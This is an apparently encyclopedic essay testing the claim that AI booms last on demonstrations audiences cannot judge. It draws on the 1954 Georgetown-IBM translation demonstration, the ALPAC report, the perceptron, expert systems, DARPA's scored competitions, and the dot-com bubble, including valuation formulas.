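# Whether AI bubbles can last on demonstrations that people cannot judge

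## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as translating a text or writing a program. Funding for the field has come in waves since the 1950s, and several of those waves ended in disappointment. One explanation is that funders saw a system do something impressive and kept paying because they could not tell good output from bad on their own, and nobody had yet measured how often the system could repeat the result.

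Stated as a chain, the claim has four links:

1. A demonstration persuades investors, public funders or customers that a system can do valuable work.
2. Trustworthy measurement of the system's reliability comes only later.
3. In the meantime the audience cannot judge the output for itself.
4. Prices and funding stay high during that interval, higher than the technology's eventual profits can justify.

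All four conditions have to hold. If testers measure the system within weeks, funding doesn't have to last long without a test. If the audience can check the output in an afternoon, a missing test matters little. If customers were already paying enough to justify the price, the demonstration did not sustain it. The booms between 1954 and 2026 differ on all these points, so each boom is a separate test of the claim.

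The claim also requires a causal link between missing measurement and high prices, since the two can occur together without one causing the other. The timing of a price fall is useful evidence. If ignorance held a price up, the price should fall when bad test results come in. A fall that follows a rise in interest rates, with no news about the technology, points to some other cause.

### Showing and measuring

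A demonstration shows a system at work on tasks and under conditions that the presenters choose. Reliability is how often the system succeeds across the ordinary range of uses, including repeated attempts at the same task. A system can look much more reliable in a demonstration than it is, even when every output shown is genuine. Suppose a system completes a task half the time. Presenters who run it five times and show only the best run will have a success to show about 97% of the time, but a customer who needs the task done correctly five times in a row will get that only about 3% of the time.

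One remedy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Presenters no longer choose the tasks, but a good score predicts reliability only if the tasks resemble the work that customers have in mind. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives the example of a tool that learns to predict disease from one hospital's images and may then fail at another. The evaluation lag, the time between a demonstration and a trustworthy measurement of reliability, can therefore continue for years after the first good benchmark score.

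Sellers have mixed motives when they measure their own systems. Thais recounts how the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a popular image-recognition benchmark, to get better figures for its marketing. Thais argues that when companies advertise abilities that may not exist, consumers, regulators and outside researchers have to check the claims, though they often have less skill for it or no access to the system. This is a reason to take the audience's ignorance seriously, but it does not show that the ignorance affects prices.

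Buyers' plans do exceed their experience. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The firm also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. It called the market for tools that catch "plausible but incorrect outputs" immature. Gartner sells advice on these problems, so its forecast of cancellations deserves some caution.

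What it means to be unable to judge an output needs more care. Verification is establishing that an output is correct, whether a person or a machine does the checking. Comprehension is a person's understanding of the output and of why it is correct. Take a shop owner who buys a program that totals invoices. The owner can add up twenty invoices by hand and confirm that the program's totals match, without understanding a line of its code. The owner has verified those twenty outputs and comprehends nothing about how the program works. (Twenty matches also say little about the odd invoice with a refund in a foreign currency, which is a question of reliability.)

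The claim about bubbles holds only if the audience cannot verify what it is shown, or finds verifying it not worth the trouble. People who merely don't understand the technology can still find out whether they are getting what they paid for. If customers can verify, investors don't have to, because they can look at whether customers come back.

### The argument from missing benchmarks

Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2025), in Time's *The AI History That Explains Fears of a Bubble*, treat measurement as the central problem in the current dispute over AI investment. Both are sociologists, and Koch studies how evaluation shapes science. They argue that crises of evaluation contributed to earlier AI busts, and that the field escaped the last of these by organising itself around benchmarks for narrow tasks such as transcribing speech.

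Koch and Peterson next discuss large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge quantities of text. The models' ability to write fluent prose surprised the field because nobody had designed the benchmarks to find it. Customers now ask them for work that has no correct answer. Koch and Peterson give the example of a slide presentation. An annual review needs different slides from a start-up's pitch to investors, and the quality of either depends on pacing, expert judgment and taste. People can recognise a good presentation, but no standard test can score it. So users and developers rely on "vibe tests", which are informal impressions of how well a model does, and on precise tests of narrow skills, which don't measure what makes such work good.

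Investors are betting on significant automation within three to five years. Koch and Peterson conclude that without reliable evaluation, nobody can know whether language models lead to that automation or to a dead end, so it is "difficult to tell" the infrastructure of the future from a bubble.

The essay supports the claim that an AI bubble would be hard to detect, but not the stronger claim that one exists. A technology that nobody can measure may be worth less than its price, or more. Bubbles are hard to detect in other industries too. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the internet boom of the 1990s, said in a 2002 speech that a bubble was very hard to identify until "its bursting confirmed its existence" (reproduced in part in Fast Data Science's *Are we in an AI bubble?*). To show that AI is a special case, Koch and Peterson would need to show that missing benchmarks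 make it harder to price than other new industries, and they do not attempt that comparison.

Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, defended the stronger statement, arguing that a speculative AI bubble exists and is about to burst. The argument rested partly on the premise that language models had reached their peak and that more chips and data centres would bring rapidly diminishing returns. Models have kept improving quickly since then, so that premise has failed. There might still be a bubble, but the claim would need other evidence.

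Koch and Peterson's premise about missing benchmarks also fits slides and marketing campaigns better than programming and mathematics, where a machine can often check the result. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* (2026), a podcast from a research group that builds AI tests, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discuss a benchmark of long programming tasks and another of real unsolved problems in mathematics. They consider saturation, when the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them, less alarming than it looks. A field with clear benchmarks can thus still run out of useful ones, which is a different problem from having no right answers.

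*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, summarises a paper in which the sociologists Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for narrowing research, so more benchmarks would not satisfy them. They argue that scientists who need a record score to publish will refine a proven method before they risk a new one, and that deep learning, the method behind today's models, gains most from this because developers can raise its scores by making systems larger.

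### Bubbles, publicity and winters

A bubble is a rise in asset prices well above the assets' fundamental value, followed by a fall. An asset's fundamental value is the sum of all its future profits, discounted because money received later is worth less than money now. In the Pomona College interview *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith describes speculators who ignore an asset's income and pay foolish prices because they expect to sell soon to "an even bigger fool". Economists have other models of how prices can depart from fundamental value, some of which don't assume foolish buyers.

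Wu (2025) describes bubbles as episodes in which prices rise much faster than underlying value, so neither a steep rise nor a later crash proves on its own that there was a bubble. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Leaving discounting aside, $10 billion is a fair price for it. Nine times out of ten the shares will fall to zero, and the buyers will look foolish although they made no mistake. Reasonable uncertainty of this kind is one rival to the four-link claim, and real demand is the other. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) found that three in four booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, but that AI companies, unlike companies in the past busts, have not so far built ahead of their paying customers.

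A wave of publicity is different from a bubble. Newspapers can cover a technology heavily even if it has no traded shares, and share prices can rise while the public pays little attention.

An "AI winter" is different from both. It mainly means a collapse of research funding, though *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) also includes a loss of interest and progress in its definition. Government grants cannot be resold, so a boom in grants cannot depend on selling to a bigger fool. It can still depend on demonstrations, so the claim has to cover funding as well as prices. Writers often blur funding booms and price bubbles. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls the 1980s enthusiasm for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, a government-funded "bubble". Haigh says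 the end of that bubble began the real AI winter, a slump of two decades.

Haigh also denies that there was a "first AI winter" in the 1970s, since the research community grew steadily through that decade. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen repeat the usual story of that winter, but their own work gives a reason to distrust such stories. They converted 16 published illustrations of AI's history to a scale from +10 (summer) to −10 (winter). The illustrations consistently showed 1995 to 2010 as cold, yet none included that period's research boom around the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by software. The scale records how people have drawn the past and includes no financial data. The internet share bubble that burst in 2000 also fell within those cold years, so an AI winter can coincide with a bubble in technology shares.

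### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known picture of technological enthusiasm is Gartner's hype cycle, introduced in 1995. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) divides this curve of expectations over time into five phases. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking (the Innovation Trigger). Use increases, but there is still more hype than proof (the Peak of Inflated Expectations). Early adopters then report poor performance and low returns (the Trough of Disillusionment). Some of them learn where the technology helps (the Slope of Enlightenment), and it eventually goes mainstream (the Plateau of Productivity). Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain the shape as the sum of a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which rises and collapses, and an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

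Gartner's hype cycle clearly resembles the four-link claim. In Gartner's older wording, early proof-of-concept stories bring publicity when often no usable product exists. People become disappointed after using the technology, which is a rough way of measuring it. The curve then shows a recovery, which is not part of the claim about bubbles. Its vertical axis shows expectations, so a peak is not evidence that any share price is too high.

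The curve has matched the record poorly. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of the charts, and Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says their predictions did "not that well." According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short digest of Mullany's analysis, many technologies died, and some major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended that work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Others spread steadily, or boom and never recover.

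These tests are all weakened by their reliance on Gartner's data about where each technology stood. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" can settle little. Still, a model that fits even its maker's own data poorly is a bad guide to anyone else's. Gartner itself concedes that some innovations "fall off along the way". A slump in expectations therefore does not guarantee a recovery, and investors cannot rely on a peak to decide when to sell.

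The curve fits AI especially poorly because AI is a changing collection of techniques. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat its history as many overlapping cycles, and some ideas have been through more than one. In a 1996 survey of software agents, the author warned that companies which failed to invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later the same author co-wrote an article calling the expectations too high. By December 2024 agents were back in fashion, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was predicting that they would take over the logic of business software.

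*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for visions of civilisational change set so vaguely in the future that nobody can verify them now, which lets attention and investment continue for longer than ordinary hype would. The paper applies the term to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a human can. The four-link claim differs because it concerns a working system that somebody could measure.

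Promises with a date are easier to score. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, collected 239 public promises that named a target year. Companies and their leaders kept about 10% of them on time. For driverless cars, they had kept 6 out of 95. Funding for single themes collapsed, falling by 86% in two years for business AI and office automation, and by 67% for computer vision. But private investment in AI as a whole never halved for long, because the money moved to the next theme.

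That pattern fits poorly with the four-link claim. People need no expertise to see that a promised year has passed without the promised car. If investors stay in the field after such public failures, their inability to judge the technology cannot be the only thing keeping them there.

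## Early demonstrations and the move to scored tests, 1954–2011

### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences for an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The next day the story ran on the front pages of the New York Times and other major American newspapers. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute.

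The system had a vocabulary of 250 Russian word stems and endings, and six rules. Hutchins reconstructed how it worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each dictionary entry held at most two English equivalents and some numerical codes. To choose between two meanings, the program looked for a code on a neighbouring word. For instance, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", so its entry made the program check the word before it. The word for "science" carried the code for the second meaning, so the program printed "science of".

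Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin also chose the sentences, which numbered a little over sixty. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "X is produced from Y". The set included no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause. With more nouns in its dictionary, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. But the newspapers preferred to quote the sentences on politics, law and daily life, and the designers had written dictionary codes to fit each of those individually. Hutchins found one elaborate chain of codes whose only purpose was to translate a phrase as "site" instead of "place of target".

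The organisers were open about how small the system was. All the newspaper reports mentioned the 250 words and six rules, and Dostert called the event a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flight. He forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

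Any reporter could have asked a Russian speaker to check the translations, which were good. But reporters could not judge whether going from six rules to a hundred was routine work or an unsolved problem, and the experts in the room encouraged them to think it was routine. The audience's problem therefore differed somewhat from the one in the four-link claim.

After the demonstration, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and later nearly $1.5 million more. Hutchins believes that Dostert's main aim was probably to attract such funds. But Dostert was also a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and the government badly wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing, so the demonstration was not the only reason for the grants. Once funded, the Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding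 for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the three agencies funding machine translation asked for an outside review. The resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, published its findings in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), almost thirteen years after the New York demonstration.

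The committee had figures from a 1965 study in which the American Institutes for Research gave people the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output that a human editor had corrected. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human one.

| Subject and version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Lower comprehension by |
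|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

The errors in machine translations were obvious without a controlled study. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants because it could not determine which meaning of the Russian word applied. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to hire people to correct them. The corrected versions cost more than ordinary human translation and took slightly longer.

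The committee printed recent output beside sentences from the 1954 system, observed that the older ones read better, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was an unfair measure of progress, because the 1954 program handled only sentences its designers had prepared for, while the later systems had to handle whatever text they were given. He is right about progress, but the comparison is still good evidence of how far a demonstration on chosen sentences can mislead.

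The committee criticized the poor quality of machine translation and also found that the government had little need for it. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington as looking for work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator. On that view, even a reliable machine would have been worth little to the agencies paying for it. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the government's need for Russian translation and ignoring commerce and industry.

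According to Hutchins, the review ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. This is the best support the period offers for the claim about demonstrations. Funding followed an impressive demonstration, continued for more than a decade without a trustworthy measurement, and stopped after an official body published one.

The dates only partly fit that summary, though. Government-backed projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. The Air Force, the largest funder, cut its spending from about $2 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, although its budget for this work had swung widely before. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972, and the University of Texas until 1975. Some funders had evidently begun to withdraw before the review appeared,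 and the review made the withdrawal general. Those early funders had been receiving the translations, and a reader of English could see how bad they were.

The committee put total spending at $19.8 million. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment, a British group and the committee's own costs.

### Experiments and displays

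In a 1988 article on public experiments, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays. He argued that the outcome of an experiment is in doubt and specialists may disagree about what it means. In a display, the presenters already know what will happen and arrange the event so that the public will find the result obvious. A display can look exactly like an experiment to people who don't know what happened beforehand.

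Collins discussed two crashes from 1984. In Britain, the state electricity board ran an unmanned train at about 100 miles an hour into a type of flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived in front of television cameras, and the board presented this as proof that the flasks were safe. Its engineers had been confident of the result, so they learned little from the crash. Critics argued that other flasks in other accidents might do worse, and viewers could not tell from the film whether the critics were right.

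In the other crash, in California, American government agencies flew an empty airliner into the ground by remote control to test a fuel additive meant to prevent a fireball. The aircraft burned, and most people who saw the pictures concluded that the additive had failed. But the plane had not struck the ground as planned, and supporters argued that ordinary fuel would have burned far worse. The organisers had hoped to settle the matter in public, but specialists ended up disputing the result, as they would with an experiment.

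The engineers behind the New York demonstration had real problems to solve, and getting a commercial computer to translate at all was new. But by the time the reporters arrived, the team knew which sentences would work.

Letting the audience choose the input is a simple way to turn a demonstration into a test. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a company founded by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Audience members asked to try other Russian texts, but the demonstrators refused every time. Hutchins concludes that "there had clearly been deception". He does not say this of the 1954 system, whose program did produce its translations from its rules.

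A lot of ordinary stage management falls between honest experiment and deception. Daniel Neyland, another sociologist, spent time inside a European project developing a surveillance system to spot events such as abandoned luggage in video from an airport and a railway station. The system only partly worked, but he watched the team arrange demonstrations for people whose approval the project needed. The team had to decide what to show, where and to whom. These choices need not involve lying, but they give the audience a better impression than the system's ordinary performance would.

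### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publicly demonstrated his perceptron, an early neural network, in Washington on 7 July 1958. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples instead of following written instructions. The special machine he had in mind did not exist yet. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* recounts that he simulated it on a five-ton IBM mainframe, which performed a very simple image-recognition task. The New York Times reported that the computer learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts, and that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its own existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces the newspaper's 13 July headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

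The press event made Rosenblatt's project famous, but the Navy was already paying for his laboratory, as Communications of the ACM notes. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI that draws on 45 interviews and archives, argues that such publicity served as a currency in a field that had no agreed way to measure results.

The best-known assessment, a mathematical proof rather than a test, came eleven years later. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could not solve certain simple problems. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold *t*. Suppose, for example, that it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b*, and should output "yes" only when exactly one input is 1.

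- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
- With only one input at 1 the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The machine therefore says "yes" when both inputs are 1, and that is wrong.

No choice of weights avoids the problem, so training cannot help. A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve it, but researchers had no widely known, practical way to train such networks until the 1980s.

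Minsky was not a neutral judge of neural networks. He had built a neural network machine in 1951 and given up on the approach, and by 1969 he was a leader of the rival school, symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. The proof alone did not show that researchers had to abandon neural networks. In a later article, Olazaran attributes that "official" verdict to the rise of symbolic AI and its control over resources.

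The perceptron does not easily fit the claim that slow measurement always makes people pay too much. The 1958 publicity was far too optimistic about the machine, but the later verdict on the method was too pessimistic, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Funders who stayed away in 1970 did not necessarily miss out on a fortune, because the computers and data that make large networks useful did not exist yet, and an investor would have waited decades for a return.

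### Toy problems and the first step

Much early AI research was on what researchers called toy problems, such as puzzles, chess positions with only a few possible moves, and simulated worlds of coloured blocks. Solving them had little value in itself but was meant to show that a method had promise. For that to be true, the method had to keep working on larger problems.

Success on a puzzle often did not carry over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A program that has ten options at each step must consider a thousand sequences to look three steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead, so a search method that looks excellent on a puzzle can be useless on a slightly larger problem. In 1966, Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system" (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking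 Epistemology*), but computer vision took decades.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, objected to the field's demonstrations mainly because a machine that does something a little like intelligent behaviour is not necessarily on a continuous path to the real thing. He credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation research, who called assuming otherwise the "fallacy of the first step". Dreyfus liked to quote his brother Stuart, who compared this assumption to claiming that the first ape to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

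Dreyfus argued that an audience cannot tell from a demonstration alone whether it is a real first step toward the goal. Some demonstrations are, and machines now translate well. But the 1954 translation program turned out not to be one, since its own makers dropped its method within months of starting the funded project.

In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar judgement in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council. He argued that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and that methods which worked on small problems failed when the possibilities multiplied. British support for AI then shrank sharply. Lighthill read the research and talked to people but ran no tests, so an official opinion was enough to reduce funding. The report's effect was mostly limited to Britain. American researchers were also criticised in those years, but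 Koch and Peterson found that the US defence research agency, DARPA, protected the leading laboratories. Their finding fits Thomas Haigh's view that the 1970s did not bring a first AI winter.

### Expert systems

For its first decades, DARPA gave the top AI laboratories large grants with few conditions, under a policy of funding people rather than projects. The first was $2.2 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers in the 1980s judged progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. They watched how other researchers in the room reacted to a speaker, but the researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another.

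This is the most direct evidence from the period that funders could not judge what they were paying for, but it does not prove that they kept paying because of their ignorance. DARPA also had a strategic motive. When Japan announced a ten-year programme to build computers for AI, the agency responded with a $1 billion programme.

Private investors joined in during the boom in expert systems, which apply specialists' rules. They worked well on narrow tasks, such as interpreting readings from a mass spectrometer or working out which loans a bank customer could get. Companies then sold these systems for much harder work, including medical diagnosis.

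Demonstrations of expert systems rarely exposed the rules that nobody had thought to write down. Koch and Peterson retell the case of a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because no one had entered a rule connecting those diseases to the patient's sex. A doctor would never need to be told this, so a developer might easily forget to include it. Adding the rule fixes that case but does not reveal what other rules are missing. A hospital that uses the system every day will run into gaps that a presenter who picks ordinary cases will hardly ever encounter.

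Expert systems had no equivalent of the ALPAC review. Customers found the failures by using them. They could recognise an absurd diagnosis, but they had to wait for unusual patients to turn up, and each customer saw only its own failures. Investors also had warnings. By 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, a prominent language researcher, were telling the public that expert systems were fifteen-year-old technology with limited intelligence. That year John McCarthy, a founder of AI, used his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to plead for more rigorous evaluation.

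In the late 1980s the start-ups closed and the funding dried up. Koch and Peterson blame the limits of the technology, promised advances that never came, and competition from cheap personal computers. That competition had nothing to do with demonstrations or measurement, since even a company selling a reliable expert system on expensive special hardware could have lost its market to the personal computer. The expert systems boom therefore partly fits the four-link claim. Investors did pay for abilities that nobody had measured, but the boom didn't come entirely from their inability to judge the product, and it didn't end entirely because of bad test results.

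### Scored competitions at DARPA

In 1969, John Pierce, who had chaired the translation review, criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. He wrote that offering to make soap 10% cheaper does not attract careless money, and that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

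Pierce's letter was an early, rude version of the claim that people fund what they cannot judge, but he had no test results to support it. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism still largely ended funding for computer research on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s. He wanted work that produced "simple, clear, sure knowledge" instead.

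In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a way to get it. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. The method acquired the name Common Task Framework, and later simply "benchmarking". It works like this:

1. The agency chooses a practical problem and cuts it down to a task that somebody can score, such as writing down the words in a recording.
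2. Organisers collect examples with correct answers. They give researchers one part to build their systems with and keep the rest hidden.
3. Each team runs its finished system on the hidden examples.
4. Organisers compute one number for every system. In speech recognition this was the share of words that the system got right.
5. The team with the best score wins the grant, and all teams have to share their methods.

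The most important part of the test is that the examples are hidden from the system's designers. The 1954 translation system would have scored perfectly on its own sentences, because its designers wrote the codes with those sentences in front of them. A test on new sentences would have exposed this in a day. The scoring also needs no expertise, so a funder who knows nothing about speech can understand the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that Bill Highleyman described many of the method's principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers. But until the 1980s, the field lacked a funder that insisted on using the method.

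A system's error rate on a test of hidden examples is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make it a good estimate of the error rate on new examples. The test data must be independent of the system, so developers cannot have trained on them. The test examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the new ones. There must also be enough of them. If a system gets 90% of 100 independent examples right, its true accuracy could easily be six percentage points higher or lower. With 1,000 examples, the margin falls to about two points.

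Customers have to be careful about the second condition. A system that scores 90% on clear recordings of people reading aloud may do much worse on a recording of two people arguing in a car.

### What scoring gained and what it narrowed

Two systems entered the 1987 competition. One, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on hand-written rules about language. The other, from BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen sounds and calculates which words most probably produced the recording. To general surprise, the statistical system won by a small margin. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical system won again, decisively.

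Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". After years of inconclusive argument, two competitions settled which approach was better. Koch and Peterson see the system's great benefit as letting a divided field agree on what worked without first agreeing on what intelligence was. One speech researcher complained that the system felt like being back in first grade.

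Scored competitions spread to other kinds of language processing, document search and computer vision. Conferences started to run their own, and companies began to sponsor them. Public rankings let outsiders see whether a field was improving and how fast. This partly protected against the kind of bubble that the four-link claim describes, because funders could find out whether a system beat last year's without understanding it or studying its presenters' faces.

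It is less clear how much a scoring system would have helped earlier. Koch and Peterson attribute the slump of the 1980s largely to the lack of evaluation, but they also report that slow computers and a shortage of data had held back the winning statistical methods. Competitions in 1965 would have revealed the failures sooner and saved funders some money, but they could not have supplied the computing power those methods needed.

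The system also had drawbacks. DARPA, rather than the researchers, now decided which problems mattered. Anything the score left out became less important, such as whether anyone could explain a system's answers or how much data it needed. Counting correct words was also a crude measure, because it treated a mistake over "the" the same as a mistake over "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. As researchers pursued record scores, they focused more narrowly on refining proven methods.

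That narrowing took a long time to appear. In the 1990s and 2000s, several types of method did about equally well on the tests, and journals still judged papers on other qualities too. Papers often included a "learning curve", a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Koch and Peterson analysed about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that different methods took turns being popular until a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. After that, publications on neural networks rose sharply while research on the other methods stagnated, and tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced the learning curves.

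## The dot-com bubble and theories of overpricing, 1995–2019

### The NASDAQ and eToys

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold shares to the public on 9 August 1995. That day the NASDAQ Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, closed at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000, and by 23 September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, a loss of nearly 77%. The fall wiped out $4.4 trillion, according to *Bubbles and Crashes* by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019). Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018. Shares in internet companies rose and fell the most. An index of 400 of these companies rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months.

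One of those companies was eToys, an online toy shop that Toby Lenk founded in 1997. Its shares went on sale at $20 in May 1999 and ended their first day at $76.56. That made the company worth $7.78 billion, more than the established chain Toys R Us, which took in about $30 million a day. eToys had sold only $30 million of goods in its whole existence and had lost slightly more than that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EToys Rockets in Biggest Debut for Southland IPO*.

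eToys shares reached $84.35 in October 1999 but opened 2000 at $26.25, according to E-Commerce Times' *The Last Days of eToys*. The fall came more than two months before the NASDAQ peaked. Sales kept growing, but so did losses, and the next Christmas season was disappointing. In February 2001 the company announced that it would file for bankruptcy, with debts of $247 million, according to CNNMoney (2015).

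Customers could easily judge what eToys sold. Parents could see whether a doll arrived before Christmas, and newspapers reported it when some toys came late. The company also published its losses every quarter. But nobody knew whether eToys could ever earn enough as an online toy shop to justify its share price. Goldfarb and Kirsch say this was "unknowable" at the time, and they note that in February 2000 investors valued a Yahoo customer at three times as much as an Amazon customer, largely by guesswork.

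The dot-com boom is therefore a poor example of people paying for a product they could not check. The websites worked, but their profits were uncertain. Economists have several theories of how such uncertainty affects prices, and they disagree even on whether it raises or lowers them.

### How uncertainty can raise a fair price

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, answered their own question with "not necessarily." They start from a standard formula for the fair price of a share:

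P = D / (r − g)

Here D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the rate at which the dividend will grow forever. Suppose D is $1 and r is 10%.

- If investors are certain that g is 5%, the price is 1 / 0.05 = $20.
- If g is 2%, the price is 1 / 0.08 = $12.50. If g is 8%, it is 1 / 0.02 = $50.
- If 2% and 8% are equally likely, the fair price is the average of $12.50 and $50, which is $31.25.

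Average growth is 5% in both the certain and the uncertain case, but uncertainty raises the price by more than half because fast growth would add $30 to the $20 share, while slow growth would take away only $7.50.

When investors find out the true growth rate, the price will move to either $50 or $12.50. Half the time, shareholders will lose 60% of their money without having made a mistake.

A share's price can fall even when news about growth is only average. If growth rates of 2%, 5% and 8% are equally likely, the fair price is $27.50, but it drops to $20 if growth turns out to be the average, 5%. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI shares, whose prices should fall relative to earnings as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

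A price fall after bad results is weaker evidence for the four-link claim than it seems, because a fair price set under uncertainty would fall too. Looking at many booms together is more informative, since people who systematically overpay should earn poor returns on average. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, which found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices predict a higher chance of a crash but not necessarily lower average returns. That result fits reasonable uncertainty better than widespread poor judgment.

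However, the simple formula can exaggerate the effect. In one of Pastor and Veronesi's illustrations, investors require a 20% return and pay 50 times the dividend. If growth is certain, it must be 18% a year to justify that price. If growth could be anywhere in a range about 14 percentage points wide, an average of 13% is enough. But over 60% of the share's value then comes from the possibility that dividends will grow by more than 19% a year forever.

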